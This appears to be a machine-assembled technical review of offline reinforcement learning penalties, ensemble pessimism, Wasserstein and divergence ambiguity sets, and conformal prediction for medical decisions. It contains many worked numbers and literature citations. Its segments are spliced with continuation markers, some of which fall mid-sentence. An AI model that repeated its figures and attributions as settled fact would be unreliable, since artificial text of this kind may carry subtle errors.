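Deep reinforcement learning represents values or environments with neural networks, for which the formulas are no longer justified. A user could still apply the linear penalty by taking a network's internal features as φ, but Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that this can produce misleading confidence, because rewards and transitions may not be linear in those features.

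Practical methods mostly use rougher measures. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) trains several networks to predict the next state and subtracts a multiple of their predicted uncertainty from the reward. SAC-N (An et al., 2021) trains N value networks and uses the lowest estimate. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the current policy favors and raises those of actions in the record, but it does not estimate uncertainty.

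Taking the minimum of an ensemble's estimates amounts to using a lower confidence bound (LCB) with an implicit multiplier on the standard deviation. If the estimates scatter normally around their mean, the lowest of 10 lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below it, and the lowest of 500 about 3.0. The number of networks therefore controls how pessimistic the estimate is.

If the ensemble members scatter around the central estimate in the same way that this estimate scatters around the truth, which is a strong assumption, then the probability that their minimum is too high can be calculated. The minimum is too high only if the central estimate is further above the truth than any of the N members is below the central estimate. By symmetry, the chance of this is 1/(N + 1), or 9 percent for 10 members and 0.2 percent for 500.

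This is the probability for a single action. If a policy can choose among 100 actions with unrelated errors, an ensemble of 10 members is almost certain to give at least one action a minimum that is too high, and an ensemble of 500 still has an 18 percent chance of doing so. A policy that favors high values will tend to find such an action. The derived penalties use a union bound to prevent this, but an ensemble has no such correction unless the user adds members.

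The assumption about scatter is also hard to defend. The members usually share the same data, architecture and training method, and differ only in their random starting points. For an action far from the data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and agree closely. If their spread is only a third of the central estimate's typical error, the minimum of 10 members is too high about 31 percent of the time. Going from 10 to 500 members reduces this to about 16 percent, whereas in the ideal case it would fall from 9 percent to 0.2 percent.

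Training can strengthen the correlation between ensemble members' errors. A value network learns from targets that include the estimated value of the next state. If all members use the same target, they all learn any error in it, and the error does not show up as disagreement between them. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed in 2022 that shared targets can turn intended pessimism into optimism, and they trained each member on its own targets. That removes one source of correlation, but the members still learn from the same data.

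### Tuning without a test environment

The relation between an ensemble's spread and its actual error can differ between data sets. Practitioners retune the multiplier because a value that works on one data set may be far too small on another. Yu and colleagues chose MOPO's coefficient separately for each data set. An and colleagues used about 10 networks for some benchmark tasks and up to 500 for others.

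The derived value of β would be a poor starting point for this search. Yin and Wang observe that offline methods often perform far better in practice than worst-case bounds suggest. A bound has to cover the hardest problem its assumptions allow, and most applications are easier. In the worked example, a user who wants a penalty of 0.16 per step would need β = 5, but no choice of δ brings β below 780.

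In ordinary machine learning, a user would tune such a setting on held-out data. Jiang and Xie explain why this is difficult for a policy. The direct approach, importance sampling, reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more or less likely it would be under the new policy. Suppose the behavior policy picked between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always takes one particular action in each state. A recorded trajectory then has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the new policy's choices. A held-out set of 10,000 trajectories has a 99 percent chance of containing no match, and the policy's estimated value is then zero, however good the policy is.

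Methods that estimate value functions can avoid this problem, but they need assumptions about which functions can represent the values. A larger class of functions may violate the usual assumption more than a smaller one, so enlarging the class is not a safe remedy. Jiang and Xie's 2025 survey still describes model selection in offline reinforcement learning as highly challenging.

Researchers who work on simulated benchmarks can choose a setting more easily by running each candidate policy in the simulator and keeping the best one, but offline learning is meant to do without this kind of interaction. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning algorithms in general are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can converge to poor policies without any diagnostic sign. A hospital that learns a treatment policy from old records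 has no simulator in which to notice this, so good benchmark scores obtained by tuning in a simulator are weak evidence of how the same method would perform in the hospital.

### What survives tuning

The theory supports the form of the penalty much better than its size. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and data set for which the expected ratio of its regret to the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the optimal path is at least a fixed constant. The same sum, multiplied by 2β, appears in their upper bound. So no algorithm can guarantee regret that shrinks faster than one over the square root of the amount of relevant data. The proofs do not settle the factor β, which is 853 in the example.

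Part of the regret theorem also still holds after tuning. The proof uses probability only to show that the penalty exceeds the estimation error everywhere. If a tuned penalty does so on the given dataset, the regret is at most twice the total tuned penalty along the optimal path. A smaller penalty that still exceeds the errors therefore gives a better guarantee than the derived one. But practitioners can't tell from the data whether the tuned penalty exceeds the errors. Good performance after tuning doesn't establish this either, since a policy can do well even when some of its estimates are too high.

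Tuning β loses the 95 percent guarantee that came with δ = 0.05, because that guarantee applied to the derived β and the tuning procedure provides no replacement. The V computed at the starting state with a tuned β does not certify the learned policy's value.

A user who can run new trials can instead get a certificate by fixing the tuned policy and then testing it. With 1,000 independent test runs and returns between 0 and 20, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent lower bound 0.77 below the average return. This bound holds for any method of choosing the penalty that does not use the test runs.

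## How large should an ambiguity set be?

In distributionally robust optimization, the radius of the ambiguity set controls the level of pessimism. For example, a retailer chooses the order quantity with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a ball of distributions around the recorded demand frequencies. The max-min rule here applies to losses instead of rewards, so the certificate is an upper bound on the expected loss.

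With a radius of zero, the retailer picks the order that would have done best on the recorded days, and that order's average loss on those days usually understates the loss to expect on future days. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) call this the optimizer's curse in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* and show that it arises even when the loss estimate for every fixed order is right on average. A very large radius makes the choice too pessimistic, because it guards against distributions that are highly implausible given the record.

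There are four main ways to set the radius. Users can make it large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution, or only large enough to bound the quantities the decision depends on. They can also tune it on held-out data, or derive the whole set from an optimality criterion.

### Two ways to measure distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose recorded demand was 10 units every day. A constant demand of 12 is at distance 2 from this record. A demand of 10 on 90 percent of days and 30 on the rest is also at distance 2, because a tenth of the probability moves 20 units.

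A φ-divergence compares probabilities instead of moving outcomes. If the record gives outcome i the frequency pᵢ and another distribution gives it the probability qᵢ, the divergence is

D = sum over i of pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where φ is a convex function that equals zero at 1 and is positive elsewhere. The choice φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives a version of the chi-square distance, and φ(t) = t ln t − t + 1 gives relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the usual definition, D is infinite if the other distribution allows an outcome that is missing from the record.

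Divergence balls and Wasserstein balls therefore guard against different distributions. If every recorded demand is 10, a divergence ball of any finite radius contains only the distribution in which demand is always 10, while a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with demands the retailer has never seen.

### Covering the true distribution

The most direct approach treats the ball as a confidence set for the true distribution. A divergence ball can serve as one when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but not when the quantity is continuous. A smooth distribution gives zero probability to the exact values in the record, so the true distribution lies outside the ball whatever its radius.

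Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, therefore use Wasserstein balls. They start from a known inequality for the distance between the true distribution and the frequencies in n independent samples. When the samples have d dimensions and extreme values are sufficiently rare, the inequality is

P(distance ≥ r) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n r^max(d,2))

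for r up to 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how quickly the tails of the distribution fall off, and the case d = 2 needs a slightly different formula. As with Hoeffding's inequality, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for r gives the radius:

r = (ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂ n))^(1/max(d,2)).

This ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the worst expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss of whichever action the optimization picks.

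The cost of this guarantee is the exponent. The table leaves out the constants and shows how the radius depends on dimension.

| Dimension d | n^(−1/max(d,2)) at 1,000 samples | Increase in data that halves the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.25 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 0.71 | about a million times |

A retailer with ten products would need about 10¹⁵ days of records to reduce the radius from 0.50 to 0.03. The failure probability δ has little effect by comparison. If c₁ is 1, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 increases the radius by 33 percent in one dimension and by 6 percent in ten.

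A sharper proof would not make the radius shrink faster. Kuhn and colleagues point out that, in general, even the best distribution concentrated on n points approaches the true one no faster than n^(−1/d). The empirical distribution already achieves this rate, so the only way to reduce the radius is to drop the requirement that the ambiguity set contain the whole true distribution.

The effect of a large radius on the decision depends on the loss function. If the loss is convex in the uncertain quantities and these can take any value, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the worst expected loss is

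average recorded loss + r × the steepest slope of the loss.

Suppose a retailer with one product loses $1 for each unsold unit and $3 for each missed sale. Raising demand by one unit then adds at most $3 to the loss, whatever the order. A radius of 2 adds $6 to the estimated loss of every order, so the best order stays the same and only the certificate gets worse. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that minimizing the average recorded loss may often work well in problems like this one because the radius doesn't affect the choice.

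When the slope depends on the action, too large a radius distorts the choice. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their own formula in practice, because its constants are larger than necessary and it doesn't use the particular data. The certificate can also hold when the true distribution lies outside the ball, so requiring the ball to contain it is stricter than the user needs.

### A small divergence ball as a variance penalty

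Divergence balls make it easier to see what a less strict demand would save, because a small one amounts to a familiar penalty. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, give the general result, which earlier papers by Lam and by Duchi and Namkoong established. For a smooth φ with a positive second derivative φ″(1), the worst expected loss over a ball of small radius r is

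average loss + √(2r/φ″(1)) × standard deviation of the loss,

plus an error of order r.

To see why, we can write each record's new weight as its old weight times 1 + Δ. The weights must still sum to 1, so Δ averages zero. For small changes, φ(1 + Δ) is about φ″(1)Δ²/2, so the radius r limits the average of Δ² to 2r/φ″(1). The expected loss rises most when Δ is proportional to the loss minus its average. The increase is then the standard deviation of the loss times the largest permitted root mean square of Δ, which is the square root in the formula.

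For the chi-square version of φ, φ″(1) is 1, and the formula is exact as long as no weight becomes negative. A radius r then corresponds to a penalty multiplier of √(2rn), so the radius must shrink like 1/n to keep the multiplier fixed as data accumulate.

Suppose order X would have had an average loss of 1.00 over 100 days, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while order Y would have had an average loss of 0.95, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard errors are 0.05 and 0.15. The penalized losses are equal at a penalty multiplier of 0.5, which corresponds to a radius of 0.00125. The rule picks Y below that radius and X above it.

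This resembles the LCB rule, but in a bandit the penalties differ mostly because some arms have fewer trials. With a record of demand, we can calculate the loss from every possible order quantity, so all quantities have the same sample size n, and the penalty is smaller for those with steadier losses.

Using a Wasserstein ball as the ambiguity set also adds a penalty, though one that depends on different features of the loss. In linear regression, one version of the ball gives the square-root LASSO, an established method that penalizes large coefficients. The ball's radius sets the strength of the penalty.

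### Covering only what the decision needs

Suppose an action's 100 recorded losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the user wants a 95 percent upper bound on its expected loss. The usual one-sided bound adds 1.645 standard errors, or 0.08, to the sample mean. A chi-square ball of radius r around the n = 100 recorded losses gives the same bound if √(2rn) = 1.645, so r = 0.0135.

Now suppose the outcomes fall into ten categories, and the ball must contain the true probabilities of all ten. In large samples, 2n times the divergence between the true probabilities and the recorded frequencies follows a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, whose 95 percent point is 16.9. With 100 observations, the radius is therefore 16.9/200, or 0.085. The same calculation works for any number of categories, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories.

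| What the ball must cover | Radius | Penalty multiplier | Amount added to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of one action | 0.0135 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Probabilities of 10 categories | 0.085 | 4.1 | 0.21 |
| Probabilities of 20 categories | 0.151 | 5.5 | 0.27 |

About 95 percent of the time, the ball with radius 0.0135 contains a reweighting of the data whose expected loss is at least as large as the true expected loss. That is enough for the upper bound to hold, even though the ball usually does not contain the true distribution. The larger balls give valid bounds on the expected value of every quantity that depends on the category, including many that are irrelevant to the decision.

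The idea comes from empirical likelihood, a statistical method that builds confidence intervals by reweighting data. Lam, and separately Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, used it to calibrate ambiguity sets. In large samples, the calibration remains valid when the same data are used to choose the action, if the problem is smooth and has a single best action, because the chosen action then gets close to the best one as the sample grows. The set needs to be larger for a finite sample with many competing actions.

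Blanchet and co-authors apply similar reasoning to Wasserstein balls, but they aim to cover the best decision. Each distribution in the ball has its own optimal decision. With their profile method, they choose the smallest radius for which, with probability 1 − δ, the truly best decision is optimal for at least one distribution in the ball.

Estimating the means of ten quantities under squared error shows how much smaller this can make the ball. The best decision is the vector of true means, so the ball only has to contain some distribution with those means. The nearest one comes from shifting every record by the same amount, and its distance from the empirical distribution is exactly the distance between the sample average and the true means. With 1,000 samples of ten independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, that distance is below 0.14 in 95 percent of data sets. It shrinks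 like 1/√n in any fixed dimension.

This method gives a confidence region for the best decision, not a bound on the loss of the chosen decision. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, adds that the method is justified only as the sample size goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, whereas robust methods are most useful when data are scarce.

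Gao proves a result for finite samples. Under conditions on the true distribution and the losses, a Wasserstein radius of order 1/√n, apart from logarithms, is enough to guarantee with high probability that

true expected loss ≤ worst expected loss over the ball + a term of order 1/n

for all actions at once. This is possible because a Wasserstein ball that covers the true distribution protects far more than a decision requires. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference in expected value over all functions with a slope of at most 1. Covering the true distribution therefore controls the error for every such function, and in high dimensions there are enormously many of them. Gao controls it only for the loss functions of the available actions. His constants still depend on the dimension, but only mildly in many applications.

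Even with a radius of the right order, the robust estimate of the best decision has a larger mean squared error in large samples than the ordinary estimate. Blanchet and colleagues note that, when the radius shrinks at the standard rate, the two estimates have the same variance in large samples, but the robust estimate has a larger bias, of order 1/√n. They accept this criticism and answer that users may care about other things, such as a reliable certificate, performance in small samples or fairness between groups.

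### Tuning the radius on data

Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, advise against theoretical radii because the formulas usually contain unknown constants, and the radii are typically too conservative even when the constants are known. In most applications, the user instead chooses the radius by cross-validation, solving the problem with each candidate radius on one part of the data and keeping the radius whose solution does best on the rest.

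Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested this on simulated portfolios of ten assets with expected yearly returns from 3 to 30 percent, where assets with higher returns were riskier. The loss was ten times the average loss in the worst 20 percent of outcomes, minus the expected return. With their distance measure, a radius r adds a penalty of 51 × r × the largest portfolio weight to the loss. A portfolio with everything in one asset has ten times the penalty of an equally weighted one, so the solution moves toward equal weights as the radius grows.

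Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn drew 200 data sets of each size and computed every portfolio's true performance. As the radius increased from zero, performance first improved and then worsened. The certificates' reliability (the share of data sets in which the true loss was no higher than the certificate) rose sharply toward 100 percent near the best radius. The researchers saw this pattern throughout their simulations but could not explain it theoretically.

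Choosing the radius by holding out a fifth of the data gave solutions that tended to outperform both the ordinary solution, which minimizes average recorded loss, and those of another robust method. Five-fold cross-validation repeats the procedure with a different fifth held out each time, averages the five radii and solves the problem again with all the data. It improved performance slightly and made the certificates much more reliable.

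A radius tuned for performance can still have an unreliable certificate, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also used the bootstrap to tune it for reliability. They resampled the data with replacement 50 times, which leaves out about a third of the records each time. For every candidate radius, they solved the problem on each new sample and compared the certificate with the average loss on the omitted records. They kept the smallest radius whose certificate was at least as high as that average loss in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the 50 samples.

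With targets of 90 and 75 percent, the certificates were noticeably more reliable than required. The 50 samples overlap, which may bias the method toward large radii. The method erred on the safe side in this market, but no theorem guarantees that it will in others.

The tuned radii shrank at about 1/√n, faster than the theoretical rate of n^(−1/10) for ten assets. This supports the view that requiring the set to cover the whole distribution is stricter than necessary, at least for losses of this kind.

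Tuning the radius is harder when the decision depends on current information, such as a demand forecast based on web searches. The user has few or no past cases with exactly the same information, so there is no held-out sample from the relevant distribution. Kannan and colleagues center the ball on a regression forecast plus past forecast errors. One of their procedures ignores the current information when selecting the radius. Another refits the regression within each fold and tests the complete method, and a third lets the radius vary with the current information. In their experiments, the procedures designed for this setting worked better than standard ones.

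### Deriving the set from an optimality criterion

All of these methods fix the shape of the ball and adjust its size. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021) instead derive the shape from the user's requirement that the probability of the true loss exceeding the certificate, called disappointment, fall at least as fast as e^(−rn) as the sample size n grows. They look for the lowest certificate that meets this requirement for every possible true distribution.

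For a finite set of outcomes, the answer is the worst expected loss over all distributions Q with

sum over i of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ r.

This is a relative entropy ball with the roles of p and q reversed from the earlier definition. Large deviations theory, the study of the probabilities of rare events, explains why. The chance that a source Q produces the frequencies p in n samples is roughly e^(−n × this sum). A source outside the ball produces the record so rarely that the set can leave it out, but leaving out a source inside the ball would allow disappointments more often than the user permits.

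The reversal lets the set include outcomes that have never occurred, whereas a ball that only reweights the data would give them zero probability. With 100 records and r = 0.03, e^(−rn) is about 0.05, and an outcome absent from the record can have a probability of up to 3 percent. This matches the standard 95 percent upper limit for an event that has not happened in 100 trials.

For success-or-failure rewards, the same ball gives a lower bound that is valid at any sample size. For option B in the bandit example, this bound is 0.589, slightly above the 0.584 that Hoeffding's inequality gives at the same failure probability.

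With more categories, the optimality result holds only in the limit. A standard bound for finite samples multiplies e^(−rn) by (n + 1)^k for k categories. With ten categories and 100 samples, that factor is about 10²⁰, and keeping the bound at 0.05 requires a radius of 0.49, compared with 0.03 without the factor.

The user also has to choose r, and if r is fixed, the set never shrinks as the sample grows. At 1,000 samples, r = 0.03 corresponds to a failure probability of about 10⁻¹³, which is far stricter than most users need. Bennouna and Van Parys showed in 2021 that the best form of certificate depends on how fast the failure probability must fall as the sample grows. If it may fall more slowly than exponentially, the optimal certificate adds a variance penalty to the average loss, much like a small divergence ball does.

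In 2025, Li, Kuhn and Sutter applied the large-deviation approach to offline reinforcement learning, for problems that run indefinitely and aim at a high average reward. Their data are a single trajectory, in which each state depends on the one before. They build the set by applying the large-deviation theory of such sequences to the frequencies of state, action and next state. They then convert each distribution in the set into the one the new policy would produce. The lowest average reward over the converted set is, in the limit, the least conservative estimate with the required reliability. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a separate penalty at every state and action, but this set limits the errors jointly, so its worst case does not have every estimate badly wrong at once.

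### Shaping and learning the set

A ball treats all directions alike, although errors in some directions matter much more to the decision. In 2023, Schuurmans and Patrinos proposed cost-aware ambiguity sets, which constrain the distributions in the direction that raises the expected cost of an approximate solution fastest. The certificate's guarantee still holds, and in their experiments the decisions were substantially less conservative than those of existing robust methods.

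Knowledge from outside the sample can also shape the set. Blanchet and colleagues describe a portfolio method that uses the volatility implied by option prices, a measure of how much traders expect prices to move. The Wasserstein calculation weights changes to each recorded return in inverse proportion to this volatility. If a return's volatility is twice the average, changing that return counts half as much as it would at average volatility, so the ball allows larger errors there.

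The center of the ball can also be chosen. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, uses one model to predict the distribution at the center and another to predict the radius from features such as sample size, dimension and market volatility. The certificate's proof still holds, because it requires only that the ball contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. If the predicted center is closer to the true distribution than the recorded frequencies are, a smaller radius provides the same coverage. Users cannot directly check whether it is closer, because they do not know the true distribution.

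The same obstacle makes the radius hard to learn. The ideal radius, given the features, is the 1 − δ quantile of the distance between the predicted and true distributions. A model can learn this only from past problems in which that distance is at least approximately known, and a single data set contains no such problems. Guo corrects the predicted radius with split conformal calibration, which sets a margin based on the errors on held-out cases.

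In tests on inventory problems, simulated portfolios and real financial data, the learned and calibrated sets could make certificates more reliable, but they did not consistently lead to smaller radii or better decisions.

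## What does a conformal coverage level guarantee about a decision?

Lower confidence bounds and ambiguity sets mostly guard against errors in an average, such as an option's mean reward or an action's expected loss. Conformal prediction deals with single outcomes, such as what is wrong with the next patient.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The method needs a trained model and a calibration sample of n cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. The user chooses a score that measures how badly an outcome fits the model's forecast. If the model gives each diagnosis a probability, a simple score is 1 minus that probability.

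The user then computes the score of the true diagnosis in every calibration case and sorts the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration scores and δ = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 0.15.

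The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 0.90, and in that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. A poor model still gives valid sets, but they tend to be large.

The 90 percent is an average over calibration samples as well as patients. With a single sample of 99 scores, the true coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 points for 9,999 scores.

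More data make the threshold steadier but do not shrink the set to a single outcome, because the set has to cover an outcome rather than a parameter. Suppose every patient's test results leave a 60 percent chance of one disease and a 40 percent chance of another. Even if we knew these probabilities exactly, a 90 percent guarantee would require listing both diseases for at least three quarters of the patients.

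### From a set to an action

Kiyani and colleagues connect these sets to decisions through a utility certificate. A policy chooses an action a(x) for a patient with features x, and the certificate ν(x) is a promised level of utility. The pair is valid if

P(utility of a(X) given the true outcome ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The aim is to maximize the average certificate. This is a form of value at risk, a financial measure that describes a gamble by a low quantile of its results instead of its mean.

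Their experiment on chest X-rays used the following utilities, which they constructed with the help of AI.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If a patient's set contains only "normal", the max-min rule selects "no action", with a certificate of 10. If the set also contains "COVID-19", "no action" could yield 0, so the rule selects "more testing", with a certificate of 4.

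The proof that this rule is minimax optimal uses an extreme distribution that average coverage of 1 − δ allows. Only one kind of patient ever arrives, and that patient always has whichever condition in the set is worst for the chosen action, so no policy can do better than the max-min value of that patient's set. This result gives the rule limited support, because the worst distribution can consist entirely of the patients with the lowest max-min value. A policy can depart from the rule for other patients and still be minimax optimal.

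A second theorem better supports using sets. Any policy with a valid certificate, even one designed with full knowledge of the data distribution, defines a set for each patient, made up of the conditions under which the policy's action yields at least the certificate. This set contains the true condition exactly when the certificate holds, so coverage is at least 1 − δ. Applying the max-min rule to these sets gives certificates at least as high as the original policy's. Someone who wants the highest average certificate therefore loses nothing by using sets, as long as the sets are designed for the utilities in question.

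### Why the best sets are not score thresholds

Ordinary conformal sets can waste coverage because they ignore utilities. Suppose two types of patient are equally common. Type 1 is normal with probability 0.55 and has COVID-19 with probability 0.40, pneumonia with probability 0.03 and lung opacity with probability 0.02. Type 2 has pneumonia with probability 0.90 and is otherwise normal. The required coverage is 95 percent.

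| How the sets are chosen | Set for type 1 | Set for type 2 | Coverage | Average certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 0.40 | Normal, COVID-19 | Pneumonia | 92.5% (too low) | 7 |
| Probability of at least 0.10 | Normal, COVID-19 | Pneumonia, normal | 97.5% | 4 |
| Designed for the decision | All four conditions | Pneumonia | 95% | 7 |

Type 1 patients need more testing in any case, so adding the two rare conditions to their set leaves the certificate at 4. It also raises their coverage from 95 to 100 percent, which allows the type 2 set to drop "normal" and raises that certificate from 4 to 10. No cutoff on predicted probability could produce these sets, because they include a condition with a 2 percent chance and leave out one with a 10 percent chance. Kiyani and colleagues also point out that the best sets need not be nested. A condition can drop out of the set as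 the coverage level rises, which cannot happen with a threshold on a fixed score.

Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), looks for such sets by giving coverage a weight β. For each patient and each coverage t, it computes θ(t), the highest utility that some action reaches with probability at least t, and picks the t that maximizes θ(t) + βt. In the example, a type 1 patient can have a certificate of 10 with coverage 0.55 or a certificate of 4 with coverage 1. For type 2, the options are 10 with coverage 0.90 and 4 with coverage 1. Any β between about 13.3 and 60 gives the sets in the last row of the table.

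In practice, the model's forecasts replace the true probabilities, and the calibration sample determines β. RAC tries each possible condition for the new patient. It adds the patient, labeled with that condition, to the sample and finds the smallest β at which the sets contain the recorded condition in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the n + 1 cases. If the patient's set at that β contains the condition being tried, RAC includes that condition in the final set. Exchangeability guarantees the coverage however bad the model is, and better forecasts lead to higher certificates.

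At every δ tested in the X-ray experiment, RAC gave higher average certificates than the max-min rule applied to sets from three other scores. Kiyani and colleagues also tested a rule that maximizes expected utility using calibrated forecasts. It had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60 percent of the patients with COVID-19. RAC did so for less than 10 percent at δ = 0.02, and its average utility was less than 5 percent lower.

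They found a similar trade-off with film recommendations from the MovieLens data set. Recommending a film that the user would rate y stars had a utility of y − 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. At δ = 0.05, RAC made 75 percent fewer recommendations of films rated one or two stars, but its average utility was 15 percent lower.

The 60 percent figure partly reflects the utility table. Taking no action scores 8 points lower than more testing if the patient has COVID-19, and 6 points higher if the patient is healthy. If these are the only two possible conditions, someone who maximizes expected utility will take no action whenever the chance that the patient is healthy is above 57 percent. A hospital that finds this reckless has reason to change the table, whichever method it uses.

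### Losses outside the set

A utility certificate puts no limit on how bad the outcome can be when the certificate fails. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this by minimizing the expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with coverage. For a given action, let L_in be the largest loss over outcomes in the set and L_out the largest loss over outcomes outside it. If the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst expected loss is

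L_in + δ × max(L_out − L_in, 0).

The worst distribution puts probability 1 − δ on the most harmful outcome in the set and δ on the most harmful outcome outside it, unless the outcomes outside are all less harmful than the worst one inside. The pure max-min rule minimizes only L_in, the largest loss inside the set.

To see when the second term matters, Wang and Dobriban converted the X-ray utilities into losses and made a second version in which the losses from severe mistakes are ten times as large. In that version, taking no action has a loss of 0 for a healthy patient and 100 for one with pneumonia or COVID-19. More testing has a loss of 6 for a healthy patient and at most 3 for anyone else. If the set contains only "normal", the max-min rule selects no action at every δ. The new rule compares 100δ with 6, so it selects more testing once δ is above 0.06. With the original losses, it would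 compare 10δ with 6, so the two rules would agree whenever δ is below 0.6, as it ordinarily is.

The experiments followed this pattern. Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP) combines the new rule with sets designed for it. With the original losses, ROCP's worst-case expected loss was close to RAC's. Its average loss was slightly higher, but it made fewer critical mistakes. With the tenfold losses, RAC's results got much worse as δ increased, while ROCP's remained stable and it almost eliminated critical mistakes.

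The formula assumes coverage of 1 − δ for every kind of patient, but the algorithm guarantees it only on average. Suppose δ is 0.05, and half of the patients have prediction sets for which a miss causes a loss of 100, while the other half lose nothing. If all the misses fall in the first half, its miss rate can be 10 percent, and the average loss over all patients is then 5. The formula gives an average of 2.5. Its value is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on the expected loss, although the rule may still lead to good decisions.

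### When one action is always wrong

The same averaging is the main weakness of conformal guarantees for decisions. Suppose a hospital uses conformal sets for 1,000 patients, and the set contains the true condition for 950 of them, so coverage is exactly 95 percent. For those 950, the rule recommends medication or no treatment. For the other 50, the set contains only appendicitis and the rule recommends surgery, but none of them has appendicitis, so every operation is a mistake.

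Ideally the guarantee would hold for each patient, but this is impossible without assumptions about the data distribution. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers still sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. With enough data, a user can get guarantees for groups defined in advance, such as age bands. The patients sent to surgery are not such a group, because the conformal sets determine who is sent, so recalibrating the sets changes who is in the group.

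Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, developed a version of RAC for this problem, called AC-RAC. It requires that, for every action a,

P(utility ≥ certificate, given that the policy takes action a) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm gives each action its own weight on coverage. If the sets that lead to surgery miss the true outcome too often, the algorithm raises the weight for surgery, which tends to enlarge those sets. This changes the action for some patients, so the algorithm recomputes everyone's action and adjusts the weights again. Under exchangeability, the final sets have the required coverage for each action. These sets always give a valid policy, but a better one may exist, because not every valid policy can still be derived from sets with the required coverage.

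On the X-ray data with δ = 0.05, the two methods compared as follows.

| | RAC | AC-RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent for more testing | 68.4% | 91.3% |
| Patients given no action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Patients quarantined | 0% | 2.7% |
| Average set size, out of 4 | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |

Zhu and colleagues cite the small increase in set size as evidence that AC-RAC is not excessively cautious. But the share of patients given no action fell by more than four fifths, which suggests that its caution has a larger downside than the increase in set size indicates. AC-RAC's average certificate was also slightly lower than RAC's. Under this utility table, sending everyone for more testing gives a certificate of 4 that never fails, so a method can meet a strict guarantee by testing nearly everyone.

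In a stress test that focused on one infrequent action, AC-RAC's coverage was 92.7 percent, better than RAC's 87.1 percent but below the guaranteed 95 percent. The theorem assumes that the algorithm minimizes its calibration objective exactly, but the experiment used up to 300 approximate steps, which may explain part of the gap. AC-RAC also takes more computation because it solves a separate optimization problem for every possible condition of each new patient. Its guarantee covers only a finite list of actions.

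### Bounding the expected loss directly

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits expected loss instead of the probability of failure. It applies when a single setting controls how cautious the decisions are, and more caution never increases the loss for any individual case. For example, a clinic might refer patients to a specialist when their predicted chance of illness is above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff leads to more referrals and never increases the loss from missed illness.

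Suppose the loss is always between 0 and B, and the user wants an expected loss of at most r. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ r.

B replaces the new case's unknown loss in the calculation. If the user could use the true loss, all n + 1 cases would enter the calculation in the same way, and exchangeability would keep the new case's expected loss at or below r. Using B can only make the setting more cautious, which cannot increase the loss.

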